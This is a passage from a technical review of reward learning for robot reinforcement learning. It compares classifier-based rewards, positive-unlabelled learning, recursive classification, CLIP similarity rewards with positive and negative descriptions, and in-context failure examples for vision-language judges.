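Only VICE combined with queries worked on all three tasks. VICE alone supplied thousands of negatives but could not learn to push the mug from 80 positives. Queries alone supplied correct labels, but too few to learn the bookshelf task. Ten trials per task are too few to distinguish a 100% success rate from, say, 90%, but the gaps between methods are much larger than that.

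The original VICE needed an action to go with each success example. In the versions used in these experiments, Singh and colleagues had the current policy fill in the action, so users only had to supply photographs. They also trained the classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. This makes its output change gradually between failure and success, which gives the policy a denser reward.

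### Treating the attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, removed the false labels without asking a person to label the robot's attempts. They treated the attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures and estimated how much those successes contribute to the training loss.

Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. With full labels, the average loss, or risk, would be

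R = η R₁(P) + (1 − η) R₀(N)

R₁(P) is the average loss on positives when the correct answer is "success", and R₀(N) is the average loss on negatives when the correct answer is "failure". There are no labelled negatives from which to calculate R₀(N). However, the unlabelled set U consists of positives and negatives in known proportions, so labelling all of it "failure" would give

R₀(U) = η R₀(P) + (1 − η) R₀(N)

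R₀(P) is the loss from wrongly labelling the positives as failures, which the user's examples are enough to estimate. Solving for the missing term and substituting it into the first equation gives the positive-unlabelled risk:

R = η R₁(P) + R₀(U) − η R₀(P)

For example, suppose 30% of the robot's states are successes, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for successes and 0.1 for failures. Labelling every state a failure gives a loss of 2.30 for each success and 0.105 for each failure, an average of 0.765. The successes account for 0.3 × 2.30, or 0.691, of that average. Subtracting this leaves 0.074, which is the contribution of the real failures, obtained without identifying which states they are.

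A large neural network can exploit the subtraction. By memorising examples it can make R₀(U) − η R₀(P) negative, which is impossible for the quantity it estimates. Xu and Denil therefore used a version with a lower limit:

R = η R₁(P) + max(−β, R₀(U) − η R₀(P))

where β is zero or a small positive number that allows for random variation between batches.

The method still needs a value for η, its estimate of the share of successes, and the true share ρ changes as the policy learns. Xu and Denil acknowledged this and used a fixed value, and 0.5 worked best on their lifting task. At an image that only successes produce, the positives have weight η f₊ and the subtraction leaves a negative weight of (ρ − η) f₊, so the ideal output is η/ρ when ρ is at least η. With η fixed at 0.5, the signal stays at full strength until half of the states are successes, then fades too.

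| True share of successes | All attempts labelled negative | Unlabelled, η fixed at 0.5 | Unlabelled, η always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The table gives the ideal output for a success, but it does not show the harm from setting η too high, which appears in the scores of failures. In Xu and Denil's lifting task, the classifier accepted everything when η was high and rejected everything when it was low.

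Their experiments also revealed a problem that the ideal formula doesn't account for. They compared their method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also trains a classifier to separate given examples from the robot's attempts, but uses recordings of an expert doing the whole task. As the policy improved, GAIL's classifier continued to accept the expert recordings it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer new ones, evidently because it had learned incidental details of the training recordings. An ideal classifier would have given every success the same score, with that score falling as the policy improved. The positive-unlabelled version accepted all the expert recordings, including the new ones.

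With 50 expert executions, the positive-unlabelled policy came close to the expert at lifting an object with a simulated arm. With 200, it clearly beat GAIL at stacking two cubes but did not reach the expert's level. The rewards came from images, but the policies received the objects' positions directly, which made their task easier.

Xu and Denil also used positive-unlabelled learning to protect an existing reward model from exploitation. This time the positives were the states on which the reward model had been trained. The classifier learned to recognise states where the reward model's scores could be trusted, and the reward was set to zero everywhere else. Without this check, one policy collected high rewards after dropping the object, because its gripper was outside the camera's view. Another blocked the camera's view of the cubes it was supposed to stack. The check removed the false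 rewards in both cases.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applied the same formula to fixed collections of recordings, also with η set to 0.5. A constant share makes more sense there because the recordings don't change, but 0.5 is still a guess about what they contain.

### Predicting future success directly

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, started from a more basic difficulty. Success examples alone don't determine how likely a state is to count as a success. By Bayes' rule,

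p(success | s) = p(s | success) × p(success) / p(s)

Positive examples show how often each state appears among the successes, p(s | success), but not how often the person was in that state overall, p(s). Suppose a person tidying a room mostly uses a shelf at eye level, while the robot's data mostly show a shelf near the floor. A method that compares the person's examples with the robot's data would rate the eye-level shelf as a better place for things, although the person would be happy with either.

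Every method in this family therefore needs an assumption about p(s). Eysenbach and colleagues assumed that the person visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's data, and noted that earlier methods, including VICE, had made the same assumption without stating it. They also analysed an alternative that assumes the worst possible p(s). This alternative favours policies that can reach many of the success examples, so a few mislabelled ones do less harm.

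Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), has no separate reward model. Its classifier C(s, a) estimates whether the robot will succeed later if it takes action a in state s. The method weights the training data so that the odds equal the discounted probability of future success:

C(s, a) / [1 − C(s, a)] = p(success later | s, a)

These odds satisfy a recursive equation, in which γ is the discount factor and s′ and a′ are the next state and action:

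odds(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(success | s) + γ E[odds(s′, a′)]

E stands for the average over what may happen next. If γ is 0.97 and success lasts once achieved, the odds at the goal are 1, so C outputs 0.50 there. It outputs 0.32 at 25 steps before the goal and 0.18 at 50 steps before. An output of 0.5 therefore means certain success in RCE, while in VICE it can mean that the signal has faded.

RCE uses negatives but adjusts their labels. The success examples have a target of 1. Each recorded step of the robot has a target of γw / (1 + γw), where w is the classifier's current estimate of the odds at the next step. If a step has no chance of leading to success, w is 0 and the step is an ordinary negative. If success is certain, w is 1 and the target is 0.49, almost the maximum for a recorded step. As the classifier improves, RCE stops labeling the robot's good steps as ordinary negatives.

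With 200 success examples per task, RCE outperformed VICE, positive-unlabelled reward learning and several imitation methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks. On some, such as hammering a nail and picking objects from a bin, the other methods made no progress. These tasks used measurements of the scene instead of camera images.

With images, RCE learned to reach for an object whose size changed at every attempt. The robot could not have reproduced any of the success images exactly, so it must have learned something more general than matching them. RCE was also the only method that made progress on clearing an object off a table. But all the methods struggled with image versions of harder tasks, and the classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated. RCE handles the labels more carefully than VICE does, but its best results are little evidence of how well it learns from a camera.

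### Sorting the attempts into successes and failures

More recent methods keep the robot's attempts as a source of negatives but first check whether each attempt failed. Biza and colleagues added this to the embedding that had rewarded the matching arm pose. They called the result goal-contrastive rewards. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_time − ω₁ S(g, g′) + ω₂ S(g, g_neg)

L_time trains the model on the order of frames in successful videos. S is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, g and g′ are final images from successful videos, and g_neg comes from the last part of a recent failed attempt. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ were both 1. Training pulls the embeddings of successful outcomes together and pushes the embeddings of failed outcomes away from them. As soon as an attempt ends with the arm in the right pose but without the block, that outcome becomes a negative example.

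The robot receives a sparse reward for success plus the change in similarity to the goal from one step to the next, so it gets no extra reward for hovering near the goal. On the harder tasks, this worked considerably better than rewarding the similarity itself at every step.

With only the temporal-order loss, the robot learned one of four simulated tasks, lifting a block, even when the embedding model continued to train on new attempts. With the full loss, it learned to pick up a cube, lift a block and move a can in all four training runs, and to stack blocks in one of four. With VICE and the other earlier methods in the comparison, it generally learned only the lifting task.

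The improvement can't all be credited to the negatives, because the full loss also contains the term for pairs of successful images. When Biza and colleagues added videos of a different robot arm, the extra videos helped only if the loss included this term.

The method also needs a success detector to recognise failed attempts. The simulator did this automatically. On real robots, Biza and colleagues used object-detection models to check whether a drawer had opened or a toy had risen, and asked GPT-4o whether a kettle was open. With the contrastive reward, the robots learned these three tasks in one to two hours, while training on the sparse success signal alone failed.

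Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, sorted whole executions. Every successful execution joins the positives, every failed one joins the negatives, and a classifier f learns to tell their steps apart. The reward is

r = r_outcome + λ clip(log [f / (1 − f)])

where r_outcome is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise, λ sets the weight of the classifier's part, and "clip" limits extreme values. Many steps of a failed execution are perfectly good, such as the initial reach for the object. Those steps are also common in successful executions, so their log-odds stay near zero and the robot loses little by repeating them.

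The set of positive examples now grows with the policy, which removes the cause of the fading. A state that only successful executions visit keeps an ideal output of 1, however often the policy reaches it. Tsao and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic environment, the best policy for the combined reward is also a best policy for the outcome reward. Real robots are not perfectly deterministic, but policies for three tasks on a real arm still exceeded 80% success. The robot did not improve on two of those tasks when it received only the outcome reward.

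Their experiments test when fixed positives are good enough. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, where training started from a pretrained policy, the full method learned faster or reached higher success rates than a variant of GAIL that kept only the successes collected before training. On two other tasks, where the policy was trained from scratch with 200 demonstrations, ordinary GAIL did as well as the full method. The derivation suggests that this is because every attempt is a failure when the success rate is 0%, so labelling them all negative causes no errors.

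Tsao and colleagues also replaced part of the negative set with successful executions on a simulated task with a can. The policy learned faster when the set contained more real failures. This is clearer evidence that negatives help than the goal-contrastive comparison because only the contents of the negative set changed, but it comes from a single simulated task.

Other recent systems have stopped retraining the reward. HIL-SERL and PAKT went back to hand-labelled negatives and kept the classifier fixed while the policy learned. *Event2Reward* (2026) used general reward models that also stayed frozen. After 30 minutes of training on three real insertion tasks, its policies succeeded an average of 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for policies trained with Robometer, another learned reward model. Both models were frozen, so the comparison doesn't show whether retraining would have helped.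 VICE's use of a policy's own mistakes as negatives has lasted, but systems now mostly label attempts by their outcome instead of labelling them all as failures.

### Which methods really use no negatives?

| Method | What the user supplies | What serves as negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a goal image | One image | Nothing |
| Loss on temporal order alone | Successful videos | No failures; earlier frames score lower |
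| VICE | Success states | Every state the policy visits |
| VICE-RAQ | Goal images and answers to queries | Every state the policy visits |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Successful executions and an estimate of η | The estimated failures among the attempts |
| Recursive classification | Success states | The robot's recorded steps, with adjusted labels |
| Goal-contrastive rewards | Successful videos and a success detector | The ends of failed attempts |
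| Success visitation matching | An outcome label for each attempt | Failed attempts |

Only the first two methods train without examples of failure, and both can reward a robot for copying the arm's pose. The other methods still need negative examples, but the user doesn't have to collect them by hand.

Automatic negatives also cover only the mistakes the robot makes. If there is no blue cup on the table during training, no attempt will show one on the plate, and the classifier may never learn that the colour matters. If there is a blue cup, VICE will label attempts that put it on the plate as negative. The methods that sort attempts by outcome will do so only if the success detector can already detect that the robot has moved the wrong cup.

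## How can a pretrained model score an image against a positive and a negative description?

A user who has no images of success can describe the goal in a sentence. The reward is then the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the sentence and the camera image. The user can add a second sentence that describes a failure or the scene in its ordinary state. Researchers have combined the two similarities in several ways, and the choice of formula can change which of two images gets the higher reward.

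### One goal description

Let v be the embedding of the camera image and g the embedding of the goal description, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is then a simple dot product:

r = v · g

Rocamonde and colleagues used this reward in their method, VLM-RM, to train a simulated humanoid robot on eight poses, each described in one sentence. The robot succeeded in all 100 rated attempts at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. These figures come from the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. One of the paper's authors rated the attempts, counting an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps.

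Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing because the two look similar. The reward also worked much better with more realistic images. With the simulator's original graphics, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100%. The robot learned to kneel with the largest of four CLIP models, but its success rate was 0% with each of the other three.

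Holding a pose is an easy case for this kind of reward because a single image shows whether the robot has done it, but manipulation is harder. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the scores of three pretrained models while an expert completed simulated manipulation tasks. The scores were very noisy and did not rise smoothly with the expert's steady progress. Adeniji and colleagues therefore used such scores only in a preliminary phase, to steer the robot towards interesting objects, and gave them a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for a novelty reward. The robot then learned each task from a hand-written reward.

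A different embedding might reduce the noise. But *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning methods, notes that most similarity rewards use CLIP and that it is unclear which embedding works best across many tasks.

### Adding a neutral baseline

Irrelevant parts of the scene, such as the floor and the lighting, affect the score, as they do with a goal image. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove this effect with a second description, the baseline, which describes the scene in its default state. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline was "a humanoid robot".

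Let b be the embedding of the baseline, and let L be the straight line through b and g. The reward moves the image embedding part of the way towards its nearest point on that line, then measures its distance from the goal:

r = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(v) + (1 − α)v − g‖²

Here proj_L(v) is the point on the line nearest to v, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the embedding moves toward that point. When α is 0, the formula reduces to the original similarity v · g.

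The effect of α becomes clearer if the gap between image and goal, v − g, is split into a part a that runs along the line and a part c at right angles to it. The projection leaves a unchanged and shrinks c, which gives

r = 1 − ½ [‖a‖² + (1 − α)² ‖c‖²]

At α = 0.5, differences that lie off the line count for a quarter of their original weight. At α = 1, only the image's position between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. This could discard important differences that the two short descriptions may not capture. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than either extreme.

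The evidence for the baseline is mainly about the shape of the reward. In MountainCar, a standard test in which a car must climb a hill, the plain CLIP reward was poorly shaped, but with realistic textures and a strong baseline correction it followed the slope of the hill. In the humanoid kneeling task, the baseline brought the reward closer to human labels of goal and non-goal images, with larger gains for smaller CLIP models. Closeness was measured by the EPIC distance, which for such tasks equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. It is unknown whether the baseline also improves the humanoid's behaviour, because the humanoid knelt in every rated attempt without it.

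### Using other goals as negatives

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared the image with the goal and with descriptions of other tasks in the same environment. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(goal | image) = exp(v · g/τ) / Σ_j exp(v · g_j/τ)

The sum covers the goal and all the alternatives g_j. A smaller temperature τ makes the softmax favour the best match more strongly. As with some success classifiers, the robot receives a reward of 1 if the probability exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise, but no one has to label any images.

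The alternatives can be near misses. If the list for "lift the red cup" includes "lift the blue cup", an image of the wrong cup should match the alternative better. If every alternative concerns a different kind of object, the comparison does little to prevent that mistake. Baumli and colleagues drew the alternatives at random from the list of tasks and kept them fixed throughout training so that the reward for a given image would not change.

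A longer list of alternatives makes a fixed threshold stricter. Suppose the goal leads every alternative by 0.08 in similarity and τ is 0.05. The goal's probability is 0.83 with one alternative but only 0.35 with nine, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept the image in the first case and reject the same image in the second. The softmax also depends only on the gaps between similarities, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. An image that matches every description poorly can therefore pass if it matches the goal slightly better than the others.

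Baumli and colleagues tested the CLIP reward in a simulated house, where an agent had to find, lift or move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where it had to open apps. Agents trained only on this reward also improved on the true task reward, though the two rewards did not match exactly. Within the training budget, Baumli and colleagues never saw the CLIP reward keep rising while true performance fell. This is encouraging, but each attempt ended as soon as the reward reached 1, so an agent could not collect the same false reward repeatedly within one attempt.

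The wording of the descriptions also mattered. The agent learned more from "Screenshot of [app] on Android" than from "Open [app]", probably because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe what a picture shows. For the same reason, "a red cup on a plate" is likely a better goal description than "put the red cup on the plate". Larger CLIP models produced more accurate rewards and better agents here too.

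### A negative description alone

For some tasks the failure is easier to describe than the goal. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, make this argument about driving. There are countless ways to drive safely, so the sentence "ego is driving safely" (ego is the controlled car) corresponds to no particular picture. A collision is much easier to picture. They therefore rewarded the car for looking unlike one:

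r = 1 − v · n

where n is the embedding of a sentence such as "White car collides with a blue car".

Ye and colleagues tested three versions in a simple highway simulator. The first used CLIP to compare the sentence with an image, and the second compared it with the latest 30 frames of video, which also show speed. The simulator normally draws cars as coloured rectangles, so for these two versions they replaced the rectangles with realistic pictures. The third version used no images. Software wrote a description of the traffic, such as how many seconds remained until a collision, and a language model compared this text with the description of a crash. The researchers report that the resulting policies handled new traffic conditions better than the methods they compared with.

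The formula can give a parked car a high reward at every step, because a parked car looks nothing like a collision. *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly this behaviour from LORD in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator with continuous steering and braking. The car averaged 0.17 km/h and completed none of the test routes. With an added reward for speed, it averaged 18.9 km/h and succeeded on 67% of the routes, but it had the highest average collision speed of all the methods tested, 2.80 km/h.

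With only a positive description as the goal ("a car is driving safely") and "a car" as the baseline, VLM-RM averaged 0.20 km/h and completed no routes.

### Subtracting one similarity from the other

Huang and colleagues combined a positive and a negative description in a weighted difference:

r = α v · g − β v · n

The weights α and β, which are unrelated to the α and β in the earlier formulas, add up to 1. A larger β makes avoiding the negative description more important. Huang and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, and used "the road is clear with no car accidents" as the positive description and "two cars have collided with each other on the road" as the negative.

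With equal weights, the two terms combine into one:

r = ½ v · g − ½ v · n = ½ v · (g − n)

The vector g − n points from the negative description to the positive one. The reward measures how far the image embedding extends in that direction, and the parts of the embedding at right angles to it have no effect. With unequal weights, the reward still depends on a single direction, αg − βn, but this direction no longer points straight from one description to the other.

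To see what the subtraction removes, let m = ½(g + n) be the midpoint of the two descriptions and u = ½(g − n) be half the difference between them. Then

v · g = v · m + v · u

v · n = v · m − v · u

The term v · m measures how well the image matches what the two sentences have in common, such as a cup, a table and a robot. It adds the same amount to both similarities, so it cancels in their difference, leaving only v · u.

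Suppose the positive description is "a red cup on a plate" and the negative is "a red cup on a table". The first image is a close-up of the cup beside the plate, which is a failure. The second shows the cup on the plate, but smaller and partly hidden by the arm. In the third, the cup has rolled out of view. The similarities in the table are invented to show how the formulas behave. The last two rows use an assumed similarity of 0.8 between the two descriptions and a τ of 0.05.

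| Score | Cup beside plate | Cup on plate | Cup out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the positive, v · g | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Similarity to the negative, v · n | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Negative alone, 1 − v · n | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Equal-weight difference | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Full projection, with the negative as baseline | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.955 |
| Softmax over the two descriptions | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

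The failure scores higher than the success on the positive description alone, 0.30 to 0.28, but the success scores higher on the difference, 0.040 to 0.025. The failure is a close-up that clearly shows a red cup, which both descriptions mention, so its similarity to the positive description is high. Its shared part, v · m, is 0.275, compared with 0.240 for the successful image. The negative description alone gives its highest reward when the cup has disappeared, the same mistake as with the parked car.

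The difference, the full projection and the softmax rank the images in the same order for a mathematical reason. If the negative description takes the place of the baseline and α is 1, the VLM-RM reward becomes

r = 1 − ½ [D/2 − (v · g − v · n)/D]², where D = ‖g − n‖

The image enters this formula only through v · g − v · n, the same quantity used in the weighted difference. The reward rises with that quantity until it reaches D²/2, where the projected image coincides with the goal, and then falls. In the example, this peak is at 0.20, well above the successful image's value of 0.08. The weighted difference has no peak and keeps increasing as v · g − v · n grows.

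A softmax over two descriptions is also a function of the difference:

p(goal | image) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(v · g − v · n)/τ])

In the example, a threshold of 0.8 accepts any image whose difference exceeds 0.069, so only the image of the cup on the plate passes. With more alternatives, the threshold no longer corresponds to a single cutoff on the difference, because the positive description is then compared with several others at once.

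With partial projection and the negative description as the baseline, the failure scores higher when α is below about 0.42, and the success scores higher when α is above it. About 96% of the squared distance between the close-up and the goal is perpendicular to the line, so the projection has to remove much of that part before the success scores higher.

The two descriptions share most of their words, which makes the score sensitive to the cup's position. But both include "red cup", so colour largely cancels out along with the background. If CLIP embeddings behaved exactly like sums of their words, a blue cup on the plate would score as high as a red one, whereas the positive description alone would score the red cup somewhat higher. Detecting the wrong cup requires a different negative, such as "a blue cup on a plate", but that negative doesn't help detect a cup left on the table.

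### How the contrast performed in driving

Huang and colleagues did not use the difference as the reward directly. They limited it to the range from −0.03 to 0 and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. The result set the car's target speed as a fraction of the maximum, and the car earned more the closer it drove to that speed:

r_speed = 1 − |speed − target speed| / maximum speed

They then multiplied this number by three others, each between 0 and 1. These measured how close the car was to the centre of its lane, how well it pointed along the road, and how steady its position was. They also added a separate task reward for success.

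If the difference is −0.015, for example, the target is half the maximum speed. If the image resembles a crash enough to bring the difference to −0.03 or below, the target is zero and a stationary car earns the full speed reward. In one recorded case, the car's reward peaked after it stopped behind a stationary vehicle. The target reaches full speed when the difference is zero, meaning the image matches both descriptions equally well, so zero is not a fixed boundary between success and failure. All three cup images in the table have positive differences, so this range would give them all the maximum value.

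The policy learned in a simulated town with 20 other cars. Huang and colleagues trained one version with both descriptions and one with each description alone, using three random seeds per version. They tested the best checkpoint from each run on ten fixed routes. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the three seeds.

| Descriptions | Success rate | Route completed | Collision speed (km/h) |
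|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.89 ± 0.10 | 1.47 ± 1.34 |
| Negative only | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.08 | 0.94 ± 0.95 |
| Both | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |

All three versions drove at average speeds between 19.2 and 19.4 km/h, so the version with both descriptions did not avoid collisions by driving more slowly. During training, it also completed an average of 4.4 routes per attempt, compared with about three for the others.

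The recorded similarities suggest that the negative description helped by revealing a collision that the positive one missed. When the car ran into the back of another, the similarity to the clear road fell and the similarity to a crash rose. During a side collision, the similarity to a crash rose sharply, but the similarity to the clear road barely changed.

The score did not detect a car leaving the road, because both similarities fell and the difference between them barely changed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their descriptions, which concern collisions and don't mention the edge of the road. Other parts of the system still responded. The lane terms reduced the reward, and the attempt ended once the car was more than 3 metres from the centre line. A robot arm without such measurements would have no protection against a failure that its descriptions left out.

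The lane and speed terms also seem to have contributed far more to the overall success than the contrast between the two descriptions. LORD and VLM-RM, which lacked these terms, completed no routes in the same simulator. An agent trained with the terms and a single description succeeded on about three-quarters of the routes, and adding a second description raised this to 93%. The comparison is inexact because the descriptions and some other details also differed between the methods.

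How much the contrast itself contributes is also uncertain. Three seeds give only a rough idea of the variation between runs, and for the single-description versions, the spread in collision speed was about as large as the average. Huang and colleagues also saw a similar effect on success when they kept both descriptions but gave the policy a different overhead view of the road, which lowered its success rate to 0.78.

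The rescaling may also have affected the comparison with single descriptions. Huang and colleagues give the range from −0.03 to 0 only for the difference of the two similarities, and a single similarity would probably lie outside it for most images. If they kept that range for the single-description versions, the target speed would hardly ever have changed, and the experiment would have compared the two-description version with versions that got almost no signal from CLIP. If they chose new ranges, the results depend partly on how well they chose them.

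CLIP's size affected the results less regularly than in the humanoid experiments. In a side collision, the largest model's difference fell to −0.14, while the smallest model's stayed near −0.02. But the car trained with the second-largest model drove at only about 2 km/h, and the car trained with the third-largest was the fastest and had the most collisions. Different models' similarities span different ranges, so a range that suits one model may set the wrong speeds for another. This may explain the uneven results, but Huang and colleagues did not test it.

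The full system's success rates were between 0.70 and 1.00 in four towns that were new to it. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of descriptions there, so it is unknown whether using both is also better in those towns.

### What the theorem establishes

Huang and colleagues also give a theorem to support the weighted difference. They assume that the embeddings accurately capture the content of images and descriptions, and conclude that maximising the reward encourages a policy to increase its similarity to the positive description and decrease its similarity to the negative one at the same time. In the proof, they point out that a state with a larger difference earns a larger reward, which is true by definition.

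The difference can grow even when the image becomes more similar to the negative description. When the cup in the example moves from out of view to the plate, the similarity to the negative description rises from 0.17 to 0.20, but the similarity to the positive description rises by more, so the reward increases from 0.005 to 0.040.

The assumption is also too strong because it excludes the problem that makes the subtraction useful, which is that real embeddings respond to irrelevant content. If CLIP measured perfectly how well an image matches "a red cup on a plate", the positive description alone would already rank the successful image first. Huang and colleagues conclude that using two descriptions leads to better policy learning, but their proof compares only the rewards of states, not policies trained with different rewards. The evidence for that conclusion comes from the driving experiment.

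A second theorem concerns robustness. It shows that a change in the image embedding can't change the reward by more than the size of the change:

|r(v₁) − r(v₂)| ≤ ‖v₁ − v₂‖

The same bound holds for a single description, so it is not a reason to prefer two. With equal weights, the difference has a tighter bound of ½‖g − n‖ times the change, or about 0.32 times the change in the cup example. However, rescaling a range 0.03 wide to run from 0 to 1 multiplies every change within it by about 33.

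Huang and colleagues add that two descriptions provide redundancy, because a disturbance that affects one similarity may leave the other intact. This is plausible for some disturbances, but one that moves the image embedding from the positive description towards the negative one lowers the first similarity and raises the second, and both changes reduce the reward.

### Replacing the descriptions with examples

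Images can take the place of the sentences. If m₊ is the average embedding of the positive images and m₋ is the average embedding of the negative images, the score becomes

r = v · (m₊ − m₋)

This score ranks images in the same order as the difference between their squared distances to the two averages. Photographs also show what the user means by success more precisely than a sentence, because they can include details the sentence leaves out. As with the success classifier, anything equally common in both sets, such as a particular arm pose, cancels out. A classifier trained on the same embeddings instead learns the direction that best separates the labels.

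Averaging the negative examples can hide rare failures. Suppose an embedding has only two entries, one for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for position (1 for on the plate, −1 for on the table). The positive image, a red cup on the plate, is (1, 1). If nine negative images show a red cup on the table, (1, −1), and one shows a blue cup on the plate, (−1, 1), their average is (0.8, −0.8). The direction from this average to the positive is (0.2, 1.8), which depends almost entirely on position.

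| Image | Score with averaged negatives | Similarity to success minus similarity to nearest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Red cup on plate | 2.0 | 1 |
| Blue cup on plate | 1.6 | −1 |
| Red cup on table | −1.6 | −1 |

With averaged negatives, the blue cup gets 80% of the score for success, even though the user supplied an example of that mistake. If the two kinds of failure are kept separate and only the similarity to the one closer to the image is subtracted, the blue cup gets the same low score as the cup on the table.

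*Adapt2Reward* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also keeps kinds of failure separate, but it learns a representation of each kind instead of storing images. It adapts a model that matches videos with text, using many captioned videos of people and a smaller set of robot videos from a few tasks. The videos of people rarely show failed attempts, so a model trained on them may not detect that a drawer is still half open, even though it can distinguish closing a drawer from opening one.

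The simplest remedy is to train the model with the cross-entropy loss on robot successes and failures. Yang and colleagues warn that, with so few robot videos, the model may learn to give high scores to the successes in its training set and low scores to everything else, including successes in new settings. Their alternative has four steps:

1. The current model computes an embedding of every failed robot video.
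2. For each task, a clustering algorithm sorts these embeddings into K groups of similar failures. The software repeats the sorting after every pass through the training data.
3. Each group receives a failure prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors that the software places in front of the embedded task description. The prompt has no wording that a person could read.
4. The text encoder turns each combination into an embedding of a failed version of the task. Training pulls a successful video towards the ordinary task description and pushes it away from all K failed versions.

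For closing a drawer, one group might contain attempts that stopped too early and another attempts in which the drawer slid open again. The user does not have to name these failures. The learned prompts have the same role as the alternative goals in Baumli and colleagues' softmax, but they represent failures of the same task, so they are closer to near misses.

Yang and colleagues assume that similar tasks fail in similar ways, so what the model learns about half-closed drawers might help it judge a half-closed door. They report better generalisation than earlier methods on simulated manipulation tasks. The clusters reflect how the model embeds failures, which may not match their causes. If the embeddings barely register colour, a blue cup on the plate may not get its own cluster. A kind of failure that never occurs in the robot videos can't produce a prompt.

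Liang and colleagues describe HiRE, a 2026 method by Niu, Han and colleagues for fine-tuning robot policies, as measuring progress relative to successful and failed states. They write that these reference points respond to changes that a similarity computed over the whole image averages away. They make the same point about SPARTA, another 2026 method, which tracks the outlines of the objects involved. In the cup task, either method could give more weight to the small region of the image that shows whether the task is complete.

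Rewarding DINO, also from 2026, keeps a pretrained image encoder fixed and trains a small network that takes the image and instruction features as input. The network learns to rank states in the same order as hand-written rewards do, so its supervision comes from simulated tasks that have such rewards.

Liang and colleagues compared 27 reward models in 2026, none of which scores images by plain CLIP similarity. Many use generative VLMs, which can take example images in their prompts.

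## Does showing a model failures in its prompt improve its judgement?

A generative VLM can take labelled examples in its prompt. For the cup task, a user can include a few photographs of a blue cup on the plate, mark them as failures and then ask about a new photograph. This is called in-context learning, and it affects the model's answer without changing its weights. The main evidence that failures in the prompt help is one experiment, and some of the improvement may have occurred because the prompt included executions that were also in the test.

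### Asking a VLM to score frames

That experiment used Generative Value Learning (GVL), a prompting method that Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. Software picks 30 frames from a video of a robot, and the VLM estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each.

When the frames are in chronological order, VLMs tend to return steadily rising percentages whatever the robot does. GVL therefore shuffles them, so that the model has to judge each frame by its content. The prompt also identifies the initial frame, because many robot videos look equally plausible when played backwards. The estimate for the k-th shuffled frame is

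v_k = VLM(E, c, o₁, x₁, …, x_T, v₁, …, v_{k−1})

Here c is the instruction, o₁ is the initial frame, x₁ to x_T are the shuffled frames, and E is a set of labelled examples, which can be empty. The input includes the model's earlier estimates, which helps keep later ones consistent.

Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro shuffled frames from other videos as examples, each labelled with its progress. They assumed that progress in an expert video is proportional to time, so frame 15 of 30 was labelled 50%. They report that these examples improved the model's progress estimates, even when the example videos showed a different task or a person instead of a robot.

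These examples were positive, and most of the test videos showed successes. The test measured how well the estimates reproduced the order of frames in expert videos. OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard* ranks VLMs on the same measure, both with no examples and with two example episodes. Its hidden test sets contain only completed tasks. A model could therefore order every frame of a successful video correctly and still accept the blue cup.

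Failed executions are also harder to label. The task isn't necessarily 50% complete halfway through a failed attempt, so elapsed time can't serve as the progress label.

### Failures as text, video and rewards

Tian and colleagues ran GVL on GPT-5 and gave the model progressively more information about failures. The executions came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which human evaluators run several policies on the same real-world task. The evaluators score each execution from 0 to 100 and explain in writing which of two executions was better.

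In the first condition, the prompt contained only descriptions of failures. A language model condensed the evaluators' comments on each task into a short list, with entries such as gripping the correct object but failing to release it. GPT-5 was instructed to lower a reward only if one of these failures was visible in the frame. The second condition added frames from real executions that showed these failures. The third also included a reward for every step of a failed execution.

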